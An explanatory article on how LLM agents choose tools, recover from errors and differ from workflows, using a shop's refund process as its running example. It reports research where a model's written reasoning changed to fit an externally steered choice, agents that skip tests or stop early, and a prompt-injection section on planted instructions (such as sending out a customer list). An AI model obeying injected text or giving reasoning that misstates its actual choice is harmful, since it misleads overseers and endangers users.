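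The wording of a tool's description affects whether the model selects the tool. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that a model's choice of tool was best predicted by how close the tool's description was in meaning to the request. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that editing only a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model use the tool up to ten times as often.

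Parameter names can matter even more when two tools do the same job. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between tools that differed in only one part of their descriptions. Renaming an email tool's `to` field as `recipient_id` reduced the tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%, close to an even split. The researchers suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, which the request didn't contain.

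A practical reason to pick one tool overrides such preferences. When a request included sending a copy to a second recipient and only one tool could do that, all five models selected that tool. When tools differed only in their names, the models often picked the first on the list. The shop could see this effect if it connected two couriers' tracking tools with nearly identical descriptions.

Reasoning that a model writes before a tool call becomes part of the context, so it changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Sun and colleagues told models to consider whether they needed a tool before acting. With this instruction, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost less accuracy for the calls it saved on easy tasks, but its accuracy on hard tasks still suffered. Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never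 produced a valid call.

### Unnecessary, missing and wrongly filled-in calls

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured both unnecessary and missing calls in 19 models. The test has 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, spread across finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. These are some of the results:

| Model | Skipped a needed call | Made an unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|
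| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 77.7% |

Across all 19 models, the rate of skipped calls ranged from 11.8% to 28.5%. Only the two Llama models made unnecessary calls more than 2% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference between them.

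Other tests found more unnecessary calls. Zeng and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems and classed a problem as simple if the model solved it at least half the time without tools. On the simple problems, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 tool calls per problem, Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.98. Access to tools lowered Gemini 3's accuracy on these problems from 98.0% to 86.5%, but raised it on harder problems from 11.9% to 62.9%. Both changes may be partly statistical noise, because the researchers used the same tool-free scores to sort the problems and to set the baseline.

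The two tests probably disagree about unnecessary calls because their instructions and tasks differ. Soni told the models when to call a tool and when to answer directly. *From Text to Voice* (2026) also found that most models do better when a request needs a call than when it doesn't. It used When2Call, a test in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for information or explain that no tool can help.

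Some models overuse tools even when their internal state indicates that they don't need them. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model, to estimate whether the model would fail a task without a tool before it produced any output. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used the probe's estimate to start each response with a sentence for or against using a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

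Once a model has selected the right tool, the most common problem is a plausible but wrong argument. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models on 750 short tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The best model got 91.2% of its responses right. Another 4.1% had wrong values and 2.8% had wrong data types, while missing parameters and invented names each made up about 0.3%. Among models with at least 80% correct responses, wrong values made up 3.2% to 9.5% of responses. Constrained output prevents wrong data types but not wrong values.

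Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 left out a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at one of the four difficulty levels. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which simulates investment-banking work, found that tool calls returned an error between 2.3% of the time (GPT-5.4) and 12% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The agents recovered from most of these errors within the same run. But this measure only counts calls that visibly failed, so it would miss a successful refund for the wrong order.

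Choosing the next step is particularly difficult when information is missing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an assumption made early in a conversation affects every later turn and may become visible only in the final answer, if at all. Anthropic's July 2026 guidance says its small Haiku models may infer missing parameters, and recommends the larger Opus models for ambiguous requests because they ask for clarification when needed.

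A strict schema can make this worse. If the refund tool requires an order number, the model has to write some number once it starts a refund call, even if the customer never gave one. It therefore has to ask before starting the call. Asking every time would waste the customer's time, so *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve later calls. "Which order do you mean?" is useful if the customer has bought two kettles, because the answer determines which payment the shop refunds, but it adds nothing if the customer has only one recent order.

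### Whether the model "decides"

In a functional sense, a language model "decides" on its next step if its output determines which action happens. Predicting tokens is enough for that, so the word can apply even if, as one objection says, the model only predicts the next token. This sense doesn't imply human-like deliberation, since the refund script also decides when it compares 34 with 30.

The word "chooses" would be better justified if the model's written reasoning produced the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before either model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict with high accuracy whether it would call a tool. The researchers then shifted the models' internal numbers in the direction associated with calling or not calling one. At the strongest settings, this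 reversed the choice in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the change.

When the intervention reversed the model's choice, its written reasoning often changed to fit. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. After the intervention, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and called the tool. So if a refund agent writes that it is paying because the carton was crushed, the shop can't assume that the crushed carton caused the refund.

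Models don't all form a decision at the same point. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene. For most of the reasoning, a probe of the model's internal activations predicted the choice barely better than a classifier that used only the text, but the probe's accuracy rose sharply at the end. When the same model answered without reasoning, the probe could predict its choice from the start. This suggests that written reasoning can help form a decision in some systems.

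A probe can also give a strong reading only because the model is about to write a particular word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe's reading of the final answer was no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, but strong one token before. This objection is weaker against Esakkiraja and colleagues, who took their readings before the chain of reasoning began and also changed the outcome by intervening.

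None of these experiments settles whether a model has goals of its own or understands what a refund means to a customer. In the kettle case, the goal comes from the shop's instructions and the customer's message. Willison argues that AI agents, unlike people, can't form their own goals or take responsibility for their decisions. He cites the rule, from a 1979 IBM training slide, that a computer must never make a management decision because it can't be held accountable. The functional sense of "decides" is compatible with that view. If the agent refunds the toaster by mistake, its output determines where the money goes, but the shop is still responsible for correcting the error.

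## How results change what the agent does next

The harness adds the result of every tool call to the model's context, so an agent can correct a mistake in the middle of a run without any change to the model's parameters.

### A failing test

Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix its refund script, which wrongly rejects requests made exactly 30 days after delivery. The agent can read files, edit them and run code, and a programmer has already written a test for the day-30 case.

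| Step | Tool call | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Day-30 test fails: expected "approve", got "refuse" |
| 2 | Read `refunds.py` | The script approves if `days_since(delivery) < 30` |
| 3 | Change `<` to `<=` in `refunds.py` | File saved |
| 4 | Run the tests | Day-30 test fails with the same message |
| 5 | Run `days_since` on the test's delivery date | 31 |
| 6 | Read `dates.py` | `days_since` adds 1 to the difference between the dates |
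| 7 | Remove the extra 1 from `dates.py` | File saved |
| 8 | Run the tests | All tests pass |

After step 2, the comparison seemed to be the problem, because "less than 30" excludes day 30. That was a real bug, but the failure at step 4 showed that there was another. In step 5, the agent found that the comparison was receiving 31, so the second bug was in the code that counts the days, which is in a different file.

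In the previous section's notation, the model samples its fifth output from `P(a | c_5)`, and `c_5` includes `o_4`, the second test failure. If the tests had passed at step 4, the same model would probably have reported success and ended the run.

The agent can only react to problems that show up in a result. Another of the shop's programs might rely on the extra day, for instance to label the day of delivery "day 1". The edit to `dates.py` would break that program, but if no test covers it, step 8 would look the same.

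### What carries over to the next run

If the shop starts a new run tomorrow, the repaired files will still be there, but the context will be empty. Given a similar bug in another script, the model would probably start with the comparison again. To benefit from the first run, the agent needs some record of it.

The simplest record is a file of notes that the harness adds to the context at the start of every run. A memory tool is more selective because it lets the model save notes during one run and search them during another. Both methods leave the parameters unchanged, so the model can use information from an earlier run only if it is in the context. Notes can also go out of date. If the agent had written after step 6 that `days_since` counts the day of delivery, the note would have been false one step later.

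Retraining, such as the reinforcement learning described earlier, does change the parameters. It affects every later run and takes up no space in the context, but it's a separate process and much slower than adding a line to a file.

### When the context fills up

If a model's context window holds 200,000 tokens, and a typical tool call and its result take up 2,000, the window fills after about 100 calls. A coding agent may need several hundred, so the harness has to free up space in the window.

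One way is to have the model summarise the run and continue from the summary. After step 4 of the example, a good summary would record that the agent had corrected the comparison and that the test still failed. If the summary mentioned only a bug in day-30 refunds, the model might examine the comparison again. WebGPT, the browser agent described earlier, worked from a summary at every step.

The harness can also delete old results. This is fairly safe for file contents, because the model can read the file again. It's riskier for a result the agent can't reproduce, such as an error message that appeared only once.

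A third option is for the model to keep notes in a file during the run and reread them as needed. But it has to write down the right details before it's clear which ones will matter. A note that the tests failed would be less useful than a note that `days_since` returned 31.

Long runs can go wrong even before the context window is full. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* that as runs lengthen, accumulated context and earlier failures can distract an agent from the bug it is supposed to fix. A larger window would postpone the need for a summary, but it would also keep those distractions in the context for longer.

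### How long a task agents can complete

Correcting mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that would ruin the result unless corrected. An agent that never corrected its mistakes would complete a 300-step task about 5% of the time (0.99^300). If it caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes, the risk per step would fall to 0.1% and its success rate would rise to about 74%. This is only an illustration, because real mistakes are not independent or equally likely at every step.

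METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs for the task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, runs each model several times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

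```text
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b * (log h - log t)))
```

Here `t` is the human time for a task, `h` is the model's time horizon, and `b` controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When `t` equals `h`, that probability is 50%.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, a horizon of around 110 minutes. It found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update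 added tasks that would take people far longer and found that models are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

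Before the November update, METR drew its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks were self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times were used for comparison knew little or nothing about the project beforehand. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, and expects time horizons to vary widely between fields.

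The update also added some tasks that require more judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to or slightly above the required standard. MIT Technology Review points out that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined. The same difficulty can arise during a run, because an agent designing a new kind of test has no equivalent of the test results that a coding agent can get after every edit and use to correct its work.

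The exact length of a time horizon is also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true value of a measured 10-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

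Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by the same factor doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

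It is harder to establish how much of the growth comes from better adaptation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says the growth "seems" to come primarily from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A time horizon can't separate the two, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to correct. METR says agents are fast partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error. But its example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so no one could plan all the steps in advance.

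### Advice in the middle of a run

A more direct test of adaptation is to add text to a running agent's context and see whether the outcome changes. Liu and colleagues did this with agents that repaired real bugs in public software projects. The agents used SWE-agent, a harness whose instructions set out a plan to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix.

A simple rule-based program checked each action before the harness carried it out. It looked for skipped phases, repeated loops and more than seven consecutive steps in the same phase. If an agent was about to submit an untested fix, for example, the program blocked the submission and added advice to the context. For milder problems, such as a long search through the code, it allowed the action and then added the advice. A stronger model wrote the advice after reading the bug report and the most recent steps. If that model had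 already given advice within the last five steps, the agent received a standard message instead.

The researchers tested three models on two sets of bugs. They used only the Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harder set.

| Model | Test set | Bugs fixed without advice | Bugs fixed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Pro | 21.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Pro | 13.2% | 28.4% |
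| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SWE-bench Verified | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 37.8% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% | 79.2% |

Success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, although the parameters of the model performing the tasks did not change. The gains were smallest for MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, so today's best models might benefit less.

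Much of the improvement probably came from the stronger model's knowledge. When the researchers used only standard messages, such as a reminder that the agent was repeating itself, success on SWE-bench Pro rose by just 1.7 to 5.8 points. They also ran the agents unaided a second time and looked only at bugs where both unaided runs had the same outcome. On those bugs, standard messages made no difference to MiniMax-M2.5 and almost none to DeepSeek-V3, while the full method still added 3.4 to 9.9 points. An agent often seems to need new information about the problem, not just a warning that it is stuck.

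The timing of the advice also mattered. In another version of the experiment, the stronger model reviewed the run every five steps, whether or not anything looked wrong. On SWE-bench Pro, this turned 99 failures into successes but also 44 successes into failures. Advice triggered by the rule-based program turned 92 failures into successes and only 11 successes into failures. Some of these changes were due to chance, since two runs of the same task can differ, but chance would affect both versions.

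### Repeated steps, false assumptions and early stops

Agents often recover when a tool returns an error, but a model that can handle a broken tool can still have trouble with a reworded request. Recovery is harder when the results contain little new information or the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

Repetition is the most visible failure. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues detected repeated reasoning or actions without progress in 95.5% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, 73.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 10.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's. These figures come from runs in which the agent received advice, and many of the loops ended once the advice arrived. A loop can continue because a repeated call usually returns the same result, which adds another example of the same action to the context and nothing new to make a different action more likely.

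In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete fix and then had trouble setting up a test for it. Without advice, it kept writing and running new test scripts until the run failed at step 55. With advice, the monitor intervened at step 22, and the stronger model suggested leaving the test scripts alone and inspecting the main code. The agent found the right place to edit, tested the change and submitted a working fix at step 33.

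A false assumption can do more damage because it affects how the model interprets later results. Liu and colleagues also tested SAGE, an earlier method in which a stronger model reads a completed run and writes a plan for a second attempt. One of these plans included an instruction to edit a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended the run without changing any code, although it had fixed the same bug without the plan. The failed searches were good evidence that the plan was wrong, but the plan stayed in the context as an instruction. SAGE lowered the success rate on SWE-bench Pro for two of the three models.

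Agents can also undo correct work. In another run, the stronger model correctly identified all five parts of a fix. MiniMax-M2.5, which had solved the problem without advice, made some of the edits but later reasoned that one was a mistake, reversed it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete fix.

Some runs end too soon. DeepSeek-V3 often skipped testing, and its unaided runs on SWE-bench Pro averaged 16 steps. When the monitor blocked such shortcuts, its runs averaged 30 steps and succeeded more often. The scheduled reviews sometimes came too late to prevent an early stop. In one run, the agent could see the faulty code at step 10, but the reviewer wrongly advised it to keep searching. By the time the reviewer suggested a fix after step 15, the agent had already decided to finish.

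More steps aren't always better. With advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs on the same bugs fell from an average of 75 steps to 47 because the agent wasted less effort. A harness that required a minimum number of steps would therefore help one model and hold back another. Requiring a passed test before the agent can submit is more useful because it adds a relevant result to the context.

### Prompt injection

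An agent has to let results influence its actions, but some results contain text someone else wrote. If a web page or an email includes a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the shop or the customer. This is called prompt injection. The author may have written the sentence to manipulate agents, but a model can also mistakenly follow an innocent one, such as a request in an old email meant for somebody else.

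The problem arises because instructions and data share one context. The shop's refund policy, the customer's message and the courier's record all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. The harness can label where each part came from, and developers can train models to give more weight to the shop's instructions than to text in a tool result. But the label is also made of tokens, and the training only makes the right response more likely. Ordinary software can send commands and data to a database separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command, but a language model has no such separation.

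The model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a result. A coding agent's job includes following an instruction in a project's documentation to run the tests with a particular command. If the same file contained an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address, following it would be a serious mistake. The two instructions may look alike, so the model has to judge whether each one serves the task it was given.

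A study by Liu and colleagues shows how strongly a few added sentences can redirect a run, although it wasn't about prompt injection. Good advice helped agents fix bugs they had failed to fix alone, and bad advice sent one agent looking for a file that didn't exist. The researchers found that weaker models often couldn't evaluate a stronger model's mistaken guidance and followed it faithfully.

The harm an injected instruction can do depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent with access to the shop's payment system could send money, unless its permissions prevent it.

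## Where the line falls between agents, workflows, chatbots and rule-based programs

Tighter permissions limit what an injected instruction can do, and so does letting the model choose fewer of the steps. Agents, workflows, chatbots and rule-based programs differ mainly in who or what decides the next step. A programmer decides it in a rule-based program, the user in a chatbot, and the model in an agent. A workflow falls between a rule-based program and an agent, because a programmer sets the order of the steps but some of them use a model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of systems that search documents before answering, describes the shift to agents as moving the choice of workflow from the designer to the model.

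### The refund process written three ways

The shop could write its refund process as rules:

```text
order = look_up_order(form.order_number)

if order.damage_box_ticked:          return refund(order)
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30:  return refund(order)
return refuse(order)
```

The tick box doesn't help the customer with the broken kettle, because the driver typed a note instead.

In a workflow, a model can read the note:

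```text
order  = look_up_order(form.order_number)
record = read_courier_record(order.parcel)
reason = model("broken, unwanted or other?", form.message)

if reason == "other":       return pass_to_employee(order)
if reason == "broken":
    damage = model("damage in transit: yes, no or unclear?", record)
    if damage == "yes":     return refund(order)
    if damage == "unclear": return pass_to_employee(order)
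if order.days_since_delivery <= 30:  return refund(order)
return refuse(order)
```

The model only supplies labels. For the kettle, these would be "broken" and "yes", so the customer would get the $80, just as with the agent.

The agent's code contains no refund logic. It only starts the agent loop with the shop's policy in the context:

```text
return agent_loop(policy, tools, customer_message, max_rounds = 20)
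```

The rules have three paths from start to finish and the workflow has seven, so a programmer can list and test every one. The model might still mislabel a message, either by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in the customer's message, but a wrong label can only send the case down another of the seven paths. The agent has four tools and up to 20 rounds, which at one call per round allows about 1.5 trillion sequences of tool names, before counting the arguments. Nearly all of these sequences are absurd and would never occur, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

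Now suppose the customer writes that the kettle arrived broken and asks for a replacement instead of money. The rules can't account for this because the form has no such option. The workflow labels the message "broken", finds damage in the courier's record and refunds $80 that the customer didn't want, and no error appears. The agent has the whole message in its context at every step. It has no tool for sending a replacement, so the sensible step is to pass the case to an employee, but the model might issue the refund instead. Once someone notices the problem, a programmer can fix the rules or the workflow for all later customers by adding a branch. For the agent, the shop can add a sentence to its policy, which makes the right action more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

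When a customer complains, the shop can explain a rule-based program's decision by pointing to the line of code that made it. The workflow's log shows which label sent the case down which path, but not why the model chose that label. The agent's log is longer and contains every call and result, but the reason for each choice may be missing. The experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can change to fit a choice that the researchers had altered.

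The rules cost almost nothing to run. The workflow makes two short model calls for the kettle, while the agent makes four, and each of the agent's calls includes everything that came before. If the first call has `s` input tokens and every step adds `r` more, then `n` calls use:

```text
total input = n * s + r * n * (n - 1) / 2
```

If the first call uses 2,000 input tokens and each later call adds 500, 4 calls use 11,000 input tokens and 40 calls use 470,000. Ten times as many calls use about 43 times as many tokens. Providers reduce the cost through prompt caching, which means they charge less for text their servers have recently processed. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested ways of matching classical texts to their translations. In that test, 85% of the agent's 75 million input tokens qualified for the discount, which cut the bill from about $8.30 to $2.03.

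### Anthropic's five workflow patterns

Anthropic's guide to building agents describes five common ways to combine model calls in a workflow.

| Pattern | How it works | Example in the shop | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | Each call works on the previous call's output, and code can check it in between | Draft a reply, check the amount, translate the reply | The content of each step |
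| Routing | A model classifies the input and code starts the matching branch | Separate refund requests from delivery questions | Which existing branch runs |
| Parallel calls | Several calls run at once and code combines their outputs | Three calls read the driver's note and code takes the majority answer | The content of each output |
| Orchestrator and workers | One model splits up a task, other calls do the parts, and the first combines the results | Investigate why a batch of kettles keeps breaking | The subtasks and how many there are |
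| Evaluator and optimiser | One call writes, another criticises, and the first revises | Revise an apology until the evaluator accepts it | The number of rounds |

Chaining takes longer than a single call but makes each call easier. Routing lets a developer write separate instructions for each kind of request. If all requests shared one set, changing it to handle refunds better could make it worse for delivery questions. Routing can also send easy requests to a cheaper model.

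Parallel calls can either divide up a task or repeat it. If the task is divided, one call might answer the customer while another screens the message for abuse. If it is repeated, the program can take the majority answer. If each of three readings of the driver's note were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time. Three calls to the same model are likely to share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

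The orchestrator pattern is a borderline case of a workflow because a model picks the subtasks. Anthropic recommends it for tasks whose parts nobody can predict, such as a code change that may affect any number of files. It recommends agents for a similar reason, when nobody can predict the number of steps. The orchestrator pattern still counts as a workflow because code fixes the outer sequence of splitting the task, doing the parts and combining the results.

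Weber (2026) notes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that some authors instead group orchestrators with agent loops, because in both a model determines how many calls the system makes. OpenAI's guide classifies a similar design, in which a manager model calls other agents as tools, as a multi-agent system.

It matters more whether the orchestrator can request more work after the workers have finished. If it can, their results affect what happens next and the system contains an agent loop; otherwise, the orchestrator can't correct a bad division of the task. According to Weber, Anthropic's Research feature has such a loop, in which a lead agent reads what its subagents have found and can then start more of them or change its strategy.

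### Comparisons on the same tasks

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compares a script with an agent on work that a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand. Both systems logged in to a laboratory's website, searched for each patient, and downloaded mammography and ultrasound reports. They processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small Google model.

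| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 s | 207 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The logs revealed why the script had downloaded the wrong documents. It sometimes read the largest frame on the web page when the report was in a smaller one, or read a frame that was still loading. The researchers corrected that code and saw no more errors of this kind. The agent missed all five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions. The researchers left the cause to future work. (They also credit the agent with downloading every expected report for 100% of registered patients, which conflicts with the five it missed.)

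The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the study didn't test the agent's ability to adapt, which is the usual reason for choosing an agent. A larger model might also have done better. But the researchers helped the agent by giving it fixed tools, written in ordinary code, for filtering exams and capturing the reports.

The costs cover only computing. The agent cost about 16 cents more per report than the script, or $11 more for a round of 71 reports, which is probably less than an hour of a programmer's pay. For a job this small, the script's accuracy and consistency are better reasons to choose it than its running cost.

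*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) made a second comparison, between an agent and a workflow that also used a model. Both used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a model. The workflow was a fixed pipeline that checked whether a question needed a search, rewrote the question, ran the search, re-ranked the results and wrote an answer. The agent's only tool was the search, and at each step the model could either search or answer.

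| Part of the task | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search: finance questions | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: questions about English | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Deciding whether to search: factual claims | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the question, average of four collections | 52.8 | 55.6 |
| Refining the results, average of two collections | 49.5 | 43.9 |

All scores run from 0 to 100. The first three rows penalise both missed and unnecessary searches, and the last two measure how high the relevant documents rank among the first ten results.

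On factual claims, the agent searched in only 49.3% of the cases that called for it. The paper's text describes the problem as unnecessary searches, but its figures imply that about 94% of the agent's searches were warranted. More likely, the model answered from memory instead of searching.

The agent's freedom to search again also helped little. It searched again in 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents stayed the same. The fixed pipeline's re-ranking step, which ran every time, was more effective. The agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.9 times as many output tokens as the pipeline, and took 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues estimate that it cost up to 3.6 times as much, and conclude that neither design is always better. They suggest letting a model handle routing and rewriting but adding a fixed re-ranking step.

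Agents do better when a tool's result shows clearly what to fix, as a failed test does. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) used the same model, Qwen3-Coder, to repair research code in a fixed series of prompts and in two coding agents. The agents consistently repaired more of the code. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared a chat-only mode with an agent mode that could work with local files. Agent mode raised the pass rates of all but the smallest Qwen models by 24 to 65 percentage points. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, gained little because they couldn't call tools reliably.

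A workflow isn't always cheaper than an agent. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), a single agent loop cost about 40% as much as a multi-agent workflow that completed the same files with the same model, Claude Opus 5, in about the same time per file. This compares only two runs, so the exact ratio means little, but it shows that a fixed structure can add model calls instead of saving them. The workflow also cost more than the agent in *When Do Agents Help?*, where the agent cost 1.8 times as much as a single model call and a workflow that added an audit of the agent's output cost 5.2 times as much. The agent's output was more reliable in structure and had fewer defects than the single call's, but the researchers couldn't establish statistically that the audit added any benefit.

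### When rules or a workflow are the better choice

Anthropic advises developers to find the simplest solution that works and add complexity only when it improves results. It considers a single model call with some retrieved text and examples enough for many applications. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need consistent handling, and agents for open-ended problems where a developer can't specify the steps in advance.

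*Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) offers a way to calculate whether an agent is worth its extra cost:

```text
energy per success = energy per attempt / success rate
```

In one example, a single call and an agent solved the same question. The agent wrote a plan, two solutions and a final answer, checked the result with a calculator, and used 6.02 times as much energy. At that ratio, even an agent that never failed would use less energy per solved question only if the single call succeeded less than about 17% of the time. The agent did better by this measure on a type of task where single calls solved at most 10% of the goals.

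The same formula works for money, but it leaves out the cost of mistakes. A refund to the wrong customer costs the shop far more than the few cents of computing behind it. For tasks that need several tools in turn, such as finding a parcel number and then its record, a script or workflow may be an alternative, but a single call isn't.

Some tasks need a model's judgment only once. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a job that copies records about a cluster of servers into a database. It estimates that the most repetitive part alone would take an agent 456 steps and 273,600 tokens on every run. If a model works out the sequence once and ordinary code repeats it, the planning uses about 54,000 tokens and each run about 150. By these estimates, the fixed sequence uses fewer tokens from the first run. A model would have to plan the sequence again if the cluster's structure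 changed.

A system can also reserve its slowest method for the requests that need it. Adaptive-RAG, one of the systems covered in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, sends each question to one of three methods: answering directly (0.35 seconds, 9% of questions), searching once (3.08 seconds, 53%), or searching in several steps (27.18 seconds, 38%). The average is about 12 seconds, less than half of what it would be if every question were searched in several steps. According to the survey, such a router is only worthwhile if it uses fewer resources than the steps it skips and makes better choices than a fixed policy.

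The shop could therefore use all three versions of the refund process. Rules can approve returns within 30 days, the workflow can handle reports of damage, and the agent can take the cases that the workflow labels "other". The agent's ability to choose the next step is most useful for these unusual requests. They are also the hardest to get right, so the agent's error rate might be higher than the workflow's even if it was the right choice for those cases.

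### Rival definitions of an agent

Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents because its customers were using "agent" for both. Some meant systems that work independently for long periods, and others meant systems that follow a set path. Anthropic calls all of them agentic systems and reserves "agent" for those in which a model directs its own process and use of tools.

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In its guide, an agent uses a model to manage the steps, recognises when the work is complete, and can stop and return control to the user if something fails. Simple chatbots and programs that only classify text don't qualify. The guide emphasises independence because it is meant to help companies find work that conventional software couldn't automate.

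Willison complains that OpenAI has not used the word "agent" consistently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes agents as AI that works for people independently, while its ChatGPT agent is a feature that controls a web browser. Its toolkit for developers is closer to Willison's own "tools in a loop". Willison wants a term that software developers can use without explaining it each time. The words "to achieve a goal" in his definition mean that the loop must end. He left out who sets the goal, because one model can set a goal for another.

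In a survey published in October 2026, Weber gives the broadest definition of an agent, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Weber wanted one vocabulary for describing whole systems, and this definition makes agents their building blocks. Other properties, such as the number of model calls per task, then describe a system's structure. A typical chat product makes one call, a workflow makes a number fixed by its process, and a coding agent has no fixed limit.

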